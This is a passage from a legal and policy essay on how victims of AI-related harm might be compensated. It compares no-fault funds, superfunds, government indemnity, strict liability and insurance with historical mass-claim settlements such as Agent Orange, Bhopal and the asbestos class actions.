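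Like Israel in 1952, British Columbia is seeking compensation for its own spending, and it can show a court the bill for a school. But it still has to prove that OpenAI is liable for it. Lee points out that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company has a duty to warn the police about a dangerous user.

The families can still sue, unlike the victims in Bhopal, whose government took over their claims. To settle everything, OpenAI would therefore need one agreement with the families to release the 37 claims and another with the province to pay for the school.

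### No-fault payments to victims

Several proposals would compensate people without requiring them to sue the developer. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* draws on vaccine injury programmes for a no-fault scheme, which pays whether or not anyone was careless.

The American vaccine injury programme, which Congress created in 1986, shows how such a scheme can work. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, goes into a trust fund. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period within which they should appear. Someone who develops a listed injury within that period does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can defeat the claim by showing another cause. People with unlisted injuries have to prove that the vaccine caused them. The programme pays 250,000 dollars for a death and up to the same amount for pain and suffering,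 in addition to medical costs and lost earnings.

Such a table would be much harder to write for AI. Millions of people receive the same vaccine, and doctors can study what happens to them in the following weeks. A chatbot gives each user different answers, and its developer may replace the model within months. A table might work for a narrow product, such as software that calculates drug doses, where the typical mistakes and their effects are fairly well known.

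A no-fault scheme would have done little for the families of those killed in the Tumbler Ridge attack. They would not have had to argue over who at OpenAI overruled whom, but an administrator would still have had to decide whether an attack by a human being counted as an injury caused by AI. If it did, compensation for the eight deaths would have totaled $2 million at the US vaccine program's rate of $250,000 per death.

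The families would also have learned less from a fund. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history, and a lawsuit led to its release. An administrator who only has to confirm that someone was injured has little reason to demand a company's records. Families who want to know what happened may decide that quick payment isn't worth giving up that information, though others would reasonably prefer the money to years of litigation.

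In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (2021), Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi address a different weakness of the courts. They argue that the law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, and that some AI systems will cause harm nobody could have foreseen. They propose guarantee schemes modelled on those in financial regulation, which repay depositors when a bank fails. The AI industry would at least partly fund the schemes, which would compensate people whose claims are extremely hard or impossible to pursue in court.

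That makes the Erdélyis' fund a supplement to litigation. It would suit a patient injured by a failure that no engineer had anticipated, but it would suit the Tumbler Ridge families less well, since their complaint is that OpenAI's staff did foresee the danger. It would be difficult to decide which claims have so little chance in court that they should qualify. Requiring claimants to lose in court first would make the fund slow, but without that requirement developers might send it claims that they ought to pay themselves.

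### Public costs and government indemnity

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has proposed an "AI superfund" to repay the public costs of harm from AI. The name comes from the American Superfund of 1980, which taxed oil and chemical companies to clean up toxic sites. The government could start cleaning up at once and seek the cost from the polluter later. The tax paid for sites whose polluter had disappeared or gone bankrupt.

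This would be far simpler for a government than British Columbia's lawsuit, because it would submit its bills for the school to an administrator instead of waiting for a judge to decide what OpenAI owed. But a fund limited to public costs would pay nothing directly to the bereaved. Such a scheme would also depend heavily on politics. The original Superfund's main taxes expired at the end of 1995, and Congress did not bring them back until the 2020s, so general taxpayers covered more of the cost in between.

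Catastrophes raise another problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a developer worth 100 billion dollars risks causing a trillion dollars of damage, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to care about the last 900 billion. Cristian Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers, or cover the claims against them, and charge each one a compulsory fee based on its risk.

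Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing that trillion-dollar loss. Its fee would be 100 million dollars a year. Halving the risk would save it 50 million a year, so it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on safety. The developer pays before anything goes wrong, and nobody has to prove harm to collect the fee.

The accuracy of the fee depends on the estimate of risk, and no statistics exist for events that have never happened. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward them through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Answers that are more common than predicted earn more, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. That may work for outside experts, but a developer facing a fee of 100 million dollars would still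 have a strong reason to understate the risk, unless the reward for honesty were very large or its own answer had little effect on the fee.

Trout recommends using the fees to help fund safety research. This might well do more good than a reserve, because no realistic reserve could cover a trillion dollars in losses. But taxpayers would then have to pay most of the compensation after a disaster. Indemnity by itself changes only who pays, so victims would still need a court or an administrator to accept their claims.

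### Strict liability and spending on prevention

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill in 2026 that relies on the courts instead of a fund. It would make developers strictly liable, so claimants would not have to show carelessness. After a harm occurred, the developer responsible would pay the people who proved their losses.

Strict liability has two advantages over a fund. The company that caused the harm pays, rather than the whole industry, and the compensation can match what a person lost. But strict liability normally removes only one of the four things a claimant has to prove. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, the plaintiffs would no longer need to argue about OpenAI's internal decisions, but they would still have to connect its product with the deaths. Claimants with small losses would still find a lawyer too expensive.

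In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed spending settlement money on prevention. This could protect many more people than the original victims but, like the Claims Conference's spending on education, it would compete with the needs of living victims. Where a few people have suffered serious injuries, their care should come first. The case for prevention is stronger when the money would otherwise be split among millions of people, at a few dollars each.

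Some preventive measures also don't require a settlement. Lee argues that British Columbia could pass a law within a single legislative session requiring companies to report threats like the shooter's to the police.

### Who would speak for the victims

A public fund can operate without any equivalent of the Claims Conference, because legislation determines who qualifies and how much they get. In the American vaccine programme, an injured person files a petition against the health secretary, so the government is the opposing party. The programme pays the petitioners' lawyers, even for many unsuccessful claims, but these lawyers help individuals with their own cases and do not negotiate the table of covered injuries or the level of payments for victims as a group.

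Victims' limited influence matters when the rules become outdated. Congress set the payment for a vaccine-related death at 250,000 dollars in 1986 and has not raised it since, although prices have more than doubled. A superfund would give victims even less influence, because its claimants would be public bodies. Under government indemnity, the main negotiations would be between the state and the developers.

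An AI fund could give victims' organisations seats on its board or a right to challenge its payment rates. Survivors' organisations waited more than 35 years to join the Claims Conference, so an administrator may not invite victims' organisations later if the fund starts without them.

### A hospital cyberattack under two schemes

Suppose criminals use AI to write and direct an attack that shuts down the computers of 20 hospitals for ten days. The hospitals divert ambulances and postpone operations. All the figures below are invented, and the no-fault fund pays for deaths at the rate used by the American vaccine injury program.

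| Loss | No-fault fund for victims | Superfund for public costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the hospitals' computers | Nothing | 60 million dollars |
| Extra staff and ambulances | Nothing | 15 million dollars |
| 50 deaths after delayed emergency care | 12.5 million dollars | Nothing |
| 1,000 patients whose condition became much worse | 40 million dollars | Nothing |
| 8,000 postponed routine appointments | Nothing | Nothing |
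| Total | 52.5 million dollars | 75 million dollars |

Under the no-fault scheme, a family applies to the administrator with hospital records. Nobody has to find the criminals or show that a developer was careless. The rules might presume that the attack caused a death if the patient needed emergency treatment at an affected hospital during the ten days and died within a month. The fund would therefore also pay for some patients who would have died anyway. Patients whose condition became much worse receive a flat 40,000 dollars.

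The superfund reimburses the hospitals, which submit invoices. The administrator checks that the spending was necessary and resulted from the attack. This is ordinary auditing and could take months instead of years. The dead patients' families receive nothing from the fund and would have to sue, probably without knowing whom.

Both schemes depend on showing that AI made a difference to the attack, which may be very hard. The criminals are unlikely to leave their chat logs behind, and they might have used several models, including an open one running on their own computers. Almost no attack will qualify if the administrator demands proof that a particular model was essential. But if any use of AI is enough, the funds will pay for most cybercrime, since criminals use the same tools as everyone else.

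The second rule seems better for victims, because a patient's need does not depend on how the criminals wrote their software. But it weakens the case for charging only AI developers, so a fund that uses it should probably get some of its money from general taxation or from the companies whose insecure software let the attackers in.

A strict liability claim would be even weaker in this case, because the hospitals would have to identify the model before they could sue its developer. An industry-wide levy would already have collected the money.

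### Insurance and developers' means of paying

Companies usually insure against large claims, but insurers have become wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities from AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

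Insurers can manage large losses if they happen independently. But a single faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once, because many businesses use the same few models. Premiums from unaffected customers would then not cover the claims. Exclusions also affect businesses that only use AI. A clinic's ordinary policy may no longer cover what its chatbot tells patients, and a small clinic is much less able than OpenAI to pay a large claim itself.

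The developers have some insurance, but it is small compared with the claims against them. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million in insurance for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said that figure was too high. Even the full amount would cover less than a third of the $1 billion that the first Tumbler Ridge families were likely to seek. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for settlements.

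Anthropic's settlement with authors has since shown that a leading developer can pay a very large sum. It cost 1.5 billion dollars, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. But Anthropic paid in instalments, at a time when investors were eager to fund it. A company that had just caused a disaster might lose its customers and investors just as the claims arrived. Many smaller developers, including those that give their models away, could never pay that much.

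AI developers could share this risk the way nuclear operators do. American law requires reactor operators to buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator has to contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide roughly 16 billion dollars. A similar rule for AI would not require developers to set aside billions in advance, and it would give each a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. But the contributions would fall due just after a catastrophe, when all the developers might be in financial trouble, so part of the money would have to be collected beforehand.

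## When a negotiated total can replace proof of individual loss

Even a fund with enough money has to divide it, and money spent on checking evidence cannot go to claimants. Courts still ask for proof of individual loss, for three main reasons. A company that has to pay for the harm it does has a reason to be careful. Proof directs money to the people who lost something, in proportion to their losses. And a trial addresses a wrong that one party did to another. A lump sum can deter a company well but compensate its victims badly, so it makes sense to consider separately, for each aim, whether a lump sum can replace individual proof.

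### Deterrence depends on the total

A company decides how careful to be before any harm occurs. It may have a rough idea of what an accident would cost, but it seldom knows who the victims will be or how much each will lose. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that measuring harm more accurately improves precautions only to the extent that companies could have foreseen what the court later measures, and that any further accuracy has no social value. *Information and the aim of adjudication* compares setting damages at the average harm with measuring each victim's actual harm. A company that cannot predict the differences between victims expects to pay the same either way, so it takes the same care, and the money spent measuring each victim's harm is wasted.

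Suppose a firm sells accounting software with a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault. If the fault occurs, 100 customers lose 50,000 dollars each and 900 lose 1,000 each, a total of 5.9 million dollars. A test costing 200,000 dollars would halve the chance of the fault. If the firm expects to compensate these losses in full, the test would save it an average of 295,000 dollars (5 per cent of 5.9 million), so it runs the test. It would make the same choice if it expected to pay every customer 5,900 dollars instead of their exact loss, because the total is the same.

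The result changes if the firm can foresee who will lose most. Suppose it knows that all 100 large losses would come from a fault in the payroll feature, which it could repair for 100,000 dollars. If it expects to pay for real losses, the fault costs it 500,000 dollars on average, so the repair is worth making. If it expects to pay a customary 1,000 dollars per customer, the fault costs it only 10,000 dollars on average, so it doesn't make the repair. The firm therefore still has reason to repair the fault when customers receive flat-rate payments, as long as the total reflects the large losses and isn't calculated from the flat rate.

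This argument depends on the total being about right, which bargaining doesn't ensure. If the 1,000 customers cannot afford a trial, they might accept 2 million dollars. A firm that expects this would spend 200,000 dollars on its test to save 100,000, so it skips the test. The Claims Conference received about a fifth of what it had asked for, and the Indian government about a seventh of its claim over Bhopal. These gaps are large enough to suggest that the claimants' weak position lowered both sums, though an opening demand isn't a measure of harm. Bargaining can also push a total too high. Anthropic faced a possible judgment of 72 billion dollars for taking books it could have bought for a few million.

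Settlements normally include a discount for the chance that the claimants would lose in court. The discount seems fair when it is unclear whether the company did anything wrong. But when everyone knows that the company caused harm and the only doubt is whether each victim could prove their own loss, the discount lets the company avoid paying for part of the harm its carelessness caused.

Harms that never lead to a claim create a further shortfall. Hylton and Miceli describe the traditional remedy as dividing the damages by the probability of liability. If courts hold the software firm liable for only half of its faults, it should pay 11.8 million dollars instead of 5.9 million for each fault where it is held liable. They estimate that the multiplier for the tort system is roughly two. Victims' proof of loss would not produce the increased damages, since these exceed what the victims in the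 case lost. A negotiated total could include the increase, though a company has little reason to agree to it.

Claimants have reasons to spend too much on evidence. The working-paper version of *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages* notes that litigants generally gain by spending on proof of damages, whatever its value to society. It makes sense for a customer who lost 50,000 dollars to pay an accountant 3,000 to prove it, but when claimants share a fixed fund, such spending mostly moves money from one claimant to another.

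### Dividing 5.9 million dollars

Now suppose the software firm pays the full 5.9 million. Deterrence is taken care of, and only the allocation plan remains.

Equal shares take almost no work to calculate. Everyone gets 5,900 dollars, which is 12 per cent of the loss for customers who lost 50,000 and almost six times the loss for those who lost 1,000. The excess paid to customers who lost 1,000 makes up about three-quarters of the fund.

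Individual hearings would correct this, but at 3,000 dollars each they would cost 3 million dollars, or 51 per cent of the fund. The remaining 2.9 million would cover 49 per cent of each loss. For nine in ten customers, the hearing would cost three times their loss.

An administrator could instead sort people into two bands from a short form, with claims of 50,000 dollars in the upper band and 1,000 in the lower. Suppose the forms put 10 per cent of each group in the wrong band. Ten of the 100 people with large losses land in the lower band, and 90 of the 900 with small losses land in the upper one. The claims then add up as follows:

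- 180 people in the upper band claim 9 million dollars.
- 820 people in the lower band claim 820,000 dollars.
- The total is 9.82 million, and the fund covers 60 per cent of it.

A person with a large loss who is correctly placed in the upper band gets about 30,000 dollars, more than they would get after a hearing. But the 90 people who lost 1,000 dollars each and were wrongly placed in that band also get about 30,000 each, which adds up to 46 per cent of the money. Ten people who lost 50,000 dollars each get only 600 each because they were wrongly placed in a lower band.

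The expensive mistakes are all in the upper band, so hearings are worth holding only there. The 180 hearings cost 540,000 dollars. If the hearings identify all 90 misplaced claims, the fund can pay 99 per cent of the claims that remain.

| Method | Cost of deciding (dollars) | Payment to someone who lost 50,000 | Payment to someone who lost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | About 0 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
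| A hearing for everyone | 3 million | 24,600 | 490 |
| Two bands, no hearings | About 0 | 30,000 (90 people) or 600 (10 people) | 600 (810 people) or 30,000 (90 people) |
| Two bands, hearings in the upper band | 540,000 | 49,500 (90 people) or 990 (10 people) | 990 |

The ten people in the wrong band still do very badly under the last method, so they need a right to appeal. If all ten appeal and win, everyone with a large loss gets about 45,000 dollars.

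These figures assume that hearings are accurate, but the medical examinations of Nazi victims in the 1950s often were not. They also depend on how unequal the losses are. If every customer had lost between 800 and 1,200 dollars, equal shares would be nearly exact, and any hearing would be a waste. A flat rate is hard to defend when a few people have lost fifty times as much as the rest and a cheap check could identify most of them.

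### When nobody can tell whose illness the product caused

In the examples so far, each customer could have proved a loss by spending enough money, but for some illnesses no amount of money would produce that proof. Suppose 100 people in a region would develop a certain cancer anyway, and exposure to a chemical causes another 20 cases. If nothing distinguishes those 20 from the other 100, each patient's claim has only a 17 per cent chance of being valid, the same as for the families in the earlier chatbot example.

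Weinstein (1984), in *In re: Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, explained how the more-likely-than-not test applies to a large group. If exposure more than doubles the number of cases, the chance that it caused any given patient's illness exceeds 50 per cent, and everyone can recover; otherwise nobody can. If each patient lost 60,000 dollars and exposure raises the number of cases from 100 to 199, the company pays nothing for almost 6 million dollars of harm. If exposure raises the number to 201, the company pays for all 201 cases, about twice the harm it caused. Weinstein added that the evidence will often put the increase in a range such as 80 to 120 per cent, which includes values above and below the 100 per cent threshold.

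Some judges make the test harder still by requiring evidence about the particular person as well as statistics. Weinstein adopted the law professor David Rosenberg's answer that this evidence is also a matter of probability. A witness or a doctor can be mistaken. Requiring such evidence does little harm in ordinary accident cases, where there is usually some, but in cases of mass exposure there is seldom any, and insisting on it could let a company escape liability when it has almost certainly injured thousands of people.

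In *Allen v. United States*, which concerned cancers among people exposed to fallout from atomic tests, another court had tried reversing the burden of proof, requiring the government to pay unless it could show persuasively that the radiation was not the cause. Weinstein thought this would make the defendant pay too much, since it can't identify the affected patients any better than they can.

His preferred solution was to try all the claims together and calculate one total. In his example, doctors expect 1,000 cancers in an exposed population but find 1,100. At an average loss of a million dollars, the manufacturers owe 100 million dollars for the 100 extra cases. Since nobody knows which patients those are, all 1,100 share the money and get about 90,000 dollars each. He found a precedent in workplace discrimination cases. When an employer has unfairly denied promotion to more people than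 there were jobs available, nobody can say who would have been promoted, but courts have still awarded pay to the group.

For the 120 patients, this method yields a total of $1.2 million, or $10,000 each. The company pays for exactly the harm it caused, but the money is divided much less accurately. The 20 patients it harmed each get a sixth of what it owes them, and the other 100 are paid for an illness it did not cause. Still, all 120 would have got nothing from individual lawsuits, and none can show a better claim than the others, so equal payments seem the fairest rule available.

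The method needs a reliable estimate of the extra cases. Weinstein noted that if doctors expected 1,000 cancers and found 1,050 instead of 1,100, most statisticians would attribute the extra 50 to chance. The usual rough test is two standard deviations, or about 63 extra cases in this example, so a court might find that the manufacturers owed nothing. Small but real increases would therefore go uncompensated. An AI developer's chat logs could at least show who had received bad medical advice, which is better evidence of exposure than most veterans had.

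### What the Agent Orange veterans received

Weinstein could not use this method for Agent Orange, because there was no reliable estimate of extra cases to multiply. The veterans' lawyers never showed that any of the diseases they listed was more common among Vietnam veterans than among similar people who had not served there. The 180 million dollars was the amount the chemical companies agreed to pay to end the lawsuit, not a measure of harm.

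The lawyers proposed paying veterans who had any of a list of diseases, from tumours and liver disorders to arthritis and heartburn, and reducing each award according to how hard the claim would have been to prove. Weinstein cited an estimate that processing might cost as much as 800 to 1,000 dollars per claim. For 245,000 claims, that would be 196 to 245 million dollars, which could have used up the entire fund. A shorter list of rare diseases would have been cheap to administer and would have paid a few thousand people several hundred thousand dollars each. Weinstein rejected both versions as arbitrary and called it a "lottery" to give a few people large awards on speculative grounds.

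Weinstein kept the evidence simple for the death and disability payments he chose instead. Families normally needed only a death certificate, and disabled veterans could rely on a finding of disability by the Social Security Administration, the agency that runs American public pensions. He excluded car accidents, murders, suicides and war wounds because they plainly had other causes. Kenneth Feinberg, the special master who designed the plan, had wanted to pay only the more heavily exposed half of the veterans. Weinstein dropped that restriction after a veterans' organisation objected that the records were too poor and the science too uncertain to support it.

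Appeals then held up the money for three and a half years. By mid-1988 interest had raised the fund to about 240 million dollars, and Weinstein assigned 170 million to the payments. In 1985 he had estimated that the highest disability award would be 12,790 dollars, spread over ten years, and the highest death payment about 3,400 dollars.

According to *Agent Orange Settlement Fund*, the programme received 105,000 claims and paid 197 million dollars to about 52,000 veterans or survivors, an average of 3,800 dollars each. Another 74 million dollars went to 83 organisations that provided counselling, medical help and other services to over 239,000 veterans and family members. For a man who could never work again, 3,800 dollars was very little, but it was several times what an equal share would have given him, and the programme spent little of the fund on disputes about his illness.

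The plan did much less for veterans who became ill later, because applications closed at the end of 1994 and cancers can take decades to appear. ABA Journal's *Today in Legal History* notes that the money ran out before all the alleged victims had received compensation, and that the US Supreme Court allowed new lawsuits in 2003. Those lawsuits failed because the companies had made the herbicide to the government's orders. Public benefits eventually helped these veterans more. Under a 1991 law, the Department of Veterans Affairs came to presume that herbicide exposure had caused a growing list of illnesses in Vietnam veterans, including several cancers and type 2 diabetes. Such a list can be revised as the science changes, even after a settlement fund has been spent.

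### Where courts draw the line

Parties can agree to a settlement that pays people who have proved very little about their individual losses. A court needs a legal basis to impose a total on an unwilling defendant, and whether it has one affects what the defendant will offer to settle.

English law mostly refuses to let a negotiated total replace proof of individual loss. Richard Lloyd sued Google for secretly tracking some 4 million iPhone users in 2011 and 2012, and suggested 750 pounds for each user, or about 3 billion pounds in total. As the UK Supreme Court's *Lloyd (Respondent) v Google LLC (Appellant)* (2021) explains, he wanted a uniform sum so that nobody would have to investigate individual circumstances. The judges unanimously stopped the claim. Data protection law at the time compensated people for financial loss or distress, but not for unlawful use of their data alone. Lloyd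 also had to show what Google had done with each person's data. The court said he could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, which users could then have relied on in their own claims. But he had a commercial funder, and individual claims would have cost more than they brought in.

The ruling left other routes open. Legal Futures' *Supreme Court strikes down £3bn Google data protection claim* reports that the court indicated a claim for misuse of private information might have succeeded without proof of damage. Parliament could also set a fixed sum per person. American copyright law sets such sums for books, and without them authors could hardly have obtained 1.5 billion dollars from Anthropic.

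Competition law is the exception in Britain, because a tribunal can award aggregate damages to a whole class without assessing what each member lost. CMS's *Google defeats Lloyd's claim* notes that the members' claims need only raise "the same, similar or related issues". In the best-known case, Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard on behalf of some 44 million consumers after the European Commission found that the company's card fees broke competition law. He argued that shops had passed the fees on in their prices, but nobody could have reconstructed what each shopper had overpaid since 1992. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that this difficulty need not stop the case, and that the tribunal could divide any award without matching it to individual losses.

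The claim once stood at 14 billion pounds. After several rulings against Merricks, it settled for 200 million pounds, or less than five pounds per consumer. The tribunal approved the settlement in 2025 and reserved half of it for consumers who came forward. If one in twenty did, each could expect about 45 pounds.

Apart from the wording of the statutes, the available evidence is a good reason to treat these two cases differently. Mastercard's fees left records, so experts could estimate the total overcharge before deciding how to divide it. Lloyd had no independent estimate of the total and instead multiplied a per-person figure by 4 million.

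American courts have gone further in using samples. Some 10,000 victims of torture, murder and disappearance under Ferdinand Marcos, the former president of the Philippines, sued his estate in *Hilao v. Marcos*. After a jury found the estate liable, the court drew a random sample of 137 from 9,541 claims, and a special master found six of those invalid. The jury used the results to set a total of about 766 million dollars for the whole class, and an appeals court upheld the method in 1996 over one judge's dissent. Schreiber and Weissbach, the special master and a lawyer who assisted him, describe the legal question as how to balance the defendant's claim to a trial in each case against the need for a manageable procedure. The estate's main legitimate interest was in not paying for false claims, and the sample accounted for those. Collecting the money was difficult, and the class received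 its first payments only in 2011, at 1,000 dollars each.

The US Supreme Court has since set a narrower test. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa sued Tyson Foods for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, which the company had not recorded. Their expert filmed 744 instances of this and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. A second expert added the average to each worker's recorded hours to see who had worked more than 40 hours in a week. A worker with 39.125 recorded hours and 2.125 hours of changing time, one hour of which had already been paid, had 40.25 hours and was owed a quarter of an hour's overtime. The second expert found that 212 workers were owed nothing under this method. The experts put the total at $6.7 million, and the jury awarded $2.9 million.

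Tyson objected that the average hid differences between workers. Justice Kennedy's 2016 opinion in *Tyson Foods, Inc. v. Bouaphakeo* upheld the award and allowed a class to use a sample if each member could have relied on it in an individual lawsuit. The workers met this test because they did similar work in one plant and their employer had failed in its legal duty to keep records. A sample would not have met it for the 1.5 million women who sued Wal-Mart for discrimination, since one woman's experience with her manager proved little about another's with a different manager. NCLC's *Supreme court affirms class certification based representative and statistical evidence* notes that the court left open whether a class may include people with no damages.

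The sampling in *Hilao* would probably fail Kennedy's test, since a prisoner could not use evidence that soldiers had tortured someone else to prove that they had tortured him. The test is more promising for claims over AI systems that apply one rule to everybody, such as software that miscalculates benefits in the same way for every applicant. It could also help claimants when a developer has destroyed its logs, but only if a law required the developer to keep them.

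### Objections from justice between the parties

Aristotle described corrective justice as restoring the balance between two people after one has wronged the other. The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib has developed this idea into a theory of private law. On this view, a wrongdoer owes repair to the person wronged and cannot settle the debt by paying someone else. The 1.2 million dollars for the 120 cancer patients therefore looks wrong. The company has paid the correct total, but it still owes 50,000 dollars to each of the 20 people it harmed, and it has given a million dollars to 100 people it did not harm.

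Defenders of the total can reply that a company still has a duty to repair harm when the victims are hard to identify. Keeping the money would repair even less, and paying everyone who might be a victim at least reaches all of the real ones. This seems right when nobody can tell who the real victims are, and for heirless claims there is nobody left to repay in any case. It does not excuse a company from identifying victims when doing so is merely inconvenient. The people shot at Tumbler Ridge are known by name, so a formula based on averages would be a poor way to compensate them.

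Money also compensates for only part of the wrong. The Agent Orange veterans got neither a finding nor an apology, and because payments were based on disability, receiving one did not establish that the herbicide had made a veteran ill. Adenauer's declaration to the Bundestag shows that a payer can acknowledge a wrong without individual proof. Claimants can bargain for an admission or for the release of documents, although the payer may then offer less money.

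A different complaint is that people have a right to their day in court. The claimant loses the chance to tell a judge what happened, and the defendant loses the chance to question each claim. Weinstein convincingly answered the defendant's side of this by arguing that a company that pays no more than the total loss it caused has no valid objection to how others divide the money. But if false claims inflate the total, as they might when the only evidence is a form on a website, the company does have a valid objection, and checking a sample of claims, as in *Hilao*, is a reasonable way to address it.

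Without a settlement, claimants could seldom realistically expect a trial. No court could have heard 245,000 veterans, and most of them could not have paid for a case. Collective hearings can preserve some of the chance to be heard that claimants lose in a settlement. Weinstein heard about 500 witnesses in five cities, and their requests helped shape the plan, including its support for children with birth defects. The victims in Bhopal had no such hearing before their government settled.

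Claimants who still want a trial can opt out if the settlement allows it. In the Agent Orange case, the veterans who opted out lost their suits. Weinstein then asked the other veterans whether the fund should take them back, and everyone who answered agreed. Readmitting them was humane and cost the fund little, because they were at most one per cent of the claimants. It could not be a general rule, since a company will pay much less for a release if anyone can sue first and return to the settlement after losing.

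### What each case left unproved

The table covers the four elements a claimant normally has to prove. "Waived" means that people could receive money without proving that element. Nearly every scheme that paid individuals kept some version of the third element, even if it required only proof that the person had been in a qualifying place or owned a qualifying book. Proof of the amount of the loss was much easier to waive.

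| Case | The defendant did wrong | The wrong causes such harm | It harmed this person | Amount of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1952 | Acknowledged | Argued for all refugees together | Waived | Waived; average cost of resettlement |
| Claims Conference, 1952 | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Persecution and need | Waived |
| West German compensation laws | Acknowledged | Acknowledged | Required; partly presumed for illness from 1965 | Flat rate for imprisonment, otherwise mostly required |
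| German forced labour fund | Waived | Waived | Relaxed evidence of forced labour | Waived |
| Agent Orange | Waived | Waived | Exposure only | Waived, but death or total disability required |
| Bhopal | Waived | Waived | Required | Broad categories of injury |
| *Hilao v. Marcos* | Proved | Proved | Sampled | Sampled |
| Tyson Foods | Proved | Proved | Own work records plus an average | Average |
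| *Lloyd v Google* | Required | Required | Court refused to waive | Court refused to waive |
| Mastercard | Found by the European Commission | Waived | Membership of the class | Waived |
| Anthropic | Found by a judge, without a trial | Waived | Ownership of a listed book | Waived |
| Indian royalty plan | No wrong alleged | Waived | Registered work | Waived |
| American vaccine programme | Waived | Presumed for listed injuries | Listed injury within a set period | Fixed sum for death, costs required |
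| Tumbler Ridge lawsuits | Required | Required | Required | Required |

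## Who may settle on behalf of the victims

When a settlement spares victims from proving their losses, a negotiator has usually agreed on the total for them. The negotiator may give up the victims' claims in return for money, and may also decide how to spend it. Giving up claims takes more authority than deciding how to spend the money, because the victims lose the right to sue. The Claims Conference needed relatively little authority in 1952 because it gave up only its own demand.

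### Four sources of authority

A body can get its authority to settle from its members, a statute, a court, or each victim who later accepts the terms. Some cases combine several sources, and the table lists each case under its main one.

| Source of authority | Cases | What binds a victim who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Claims Conference, 1952 | Nothing, since living victims kept their claims |
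| Statute or government power | Israel, 1952; West German compensation laws; unclaimed property in East Germany; Bhopal; Indian royalty plan; American vaccine programme | The law, as far as it limits or replaces individual claims |
| Court appointment | Agent Orange; *Hilao v. Marcos*; Tyson Foods; Mastercard; Anthropic | The court's judgment, usually unless the victim opts out in time |
| Acceptance by each victim | German forced labour fund; any settlement with the Tumbler Ridge families | The victim's own signature |

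*Lloyd v Google* does not appear in the table because the UK Supreme Court stopped the claim.

Membership gives the least power over outsiders. An association can speak for its members as far as its rules allow, but the Claims Conference's members were organisations, and most survivors had never voted for those organisations' leaders. A statute can bind everyone, including people not yet born, but the government may have interests of its own, as critics said of the Indian government, which had an exclusive mandate over the Bhopal claims.

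A court can review both who represents the victims and the terms of the settlement, but it relies heavily on what the two sides tell it. The fairest source of authority to settle seems to be each victim's own acceptance, but only if victims can realistically refuse. The forced labourers had to sign before they knew what they would receive, and German law barred them from suing in Germany even if they refused.

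### People who are not yet ill

Groups of victims who share a fixed total have conflicting interests, and the conflict is worst when some do not yet know they are victims.

Asbestos diseases can take 40 years to appear. A committee of American judges reported that by 1991 asbestos litigation cost nearly twice what victims recovered. Twenty former manufacturers then sought to settle future claims as well as existing ones. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc., et al. v. Windsor et al* (1997) recounts that they told leading claimants' lawyers they would resist settling pending cases without "some kind of protection for the future". The lawyers negotiated two settlements. In one, the companies promised more than 200 million dollars to clients who had already sued. The other covered people who had not yet sued, although they or their relatives had been exposed to asbestos. The two sides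 filed this second settlement on a single day in January 1993, together with the lawsuit it was meant to resolve and the companies' answer.

The settlement offered between 20,000 and 200,000 dollars for most cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Objectors said the average recovery in California was almost 420,000 dollars. The amounts would not rise with inflation, so if inflation were 3 per cent a year, someone who fell ill after 30 years would get at most about 82,000 dollars in 1993 money. Only a few people a year could reject their award and go to court, but the companies could withdraw from the settlement after ten years.

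The Supreme Court rejected the settlement. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that people already ill wanted generous immediate payments, while those who had only been exposed needed a large fund protected against inflation. Nine lead claimants, some with illness in the family and some without, represented everybody, so nobody was assigned to bargain for the healthy alone. Many people did not know they had been exposed, so the three-month opt-out period did little to help them. The settlement also covered some future spouses and children, whom no notice could reach.

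The ruling sent victims back to slow and expensive courts. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part, thought the majority underestimated the need for a settlement. Ginsburg accepted that a national compensation scheme might serve victims best, but said that only Congress could create one, and Congress has not done so.

Two years later the court rejected another asbestos settlement, in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corporation* (reproduced by FindLaw). Fibreboard's two main insurers were to provide 1.525 billion dollars. One of them insisted on "total peace", meaning no unknown future claims, so the negotiators gave nobody a right to opt out. American law allows this when a fund is too small to pay everyone, since the first people to sue could otherwise empty it. But the parties had not shown that anything except their own agreement limited this fund. Fibreboard, which the lower courts valued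 at 235 million dollars, would have contributed only 500,000 dollars apart from insurance money.

The lawyers for the class also had a reason to accept a poor offer. Some of them had just settled 45,000 other claims against Fibreboard for above-average amounts, and half of that money depended on either the class settlement succeeding or Fibreboard winning a dispute with its insurers. The court held that people with present claims and people with future claims needed separate representation.

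AI could cause harm with a similar delay. A chatbot's bad advice might lead a patient to skip a screening test, and the cancer might appear years later. If AI companions harm some of the children who use them, the damage may not be clear until those children are adults. A developer will pay more for a release that covers such claims, so lawyers whose clients have already been harmed are tempted to give those claims away. Anthropic's settlement largely avoided this problem by leaving authors free to sue over anything Claude produces.

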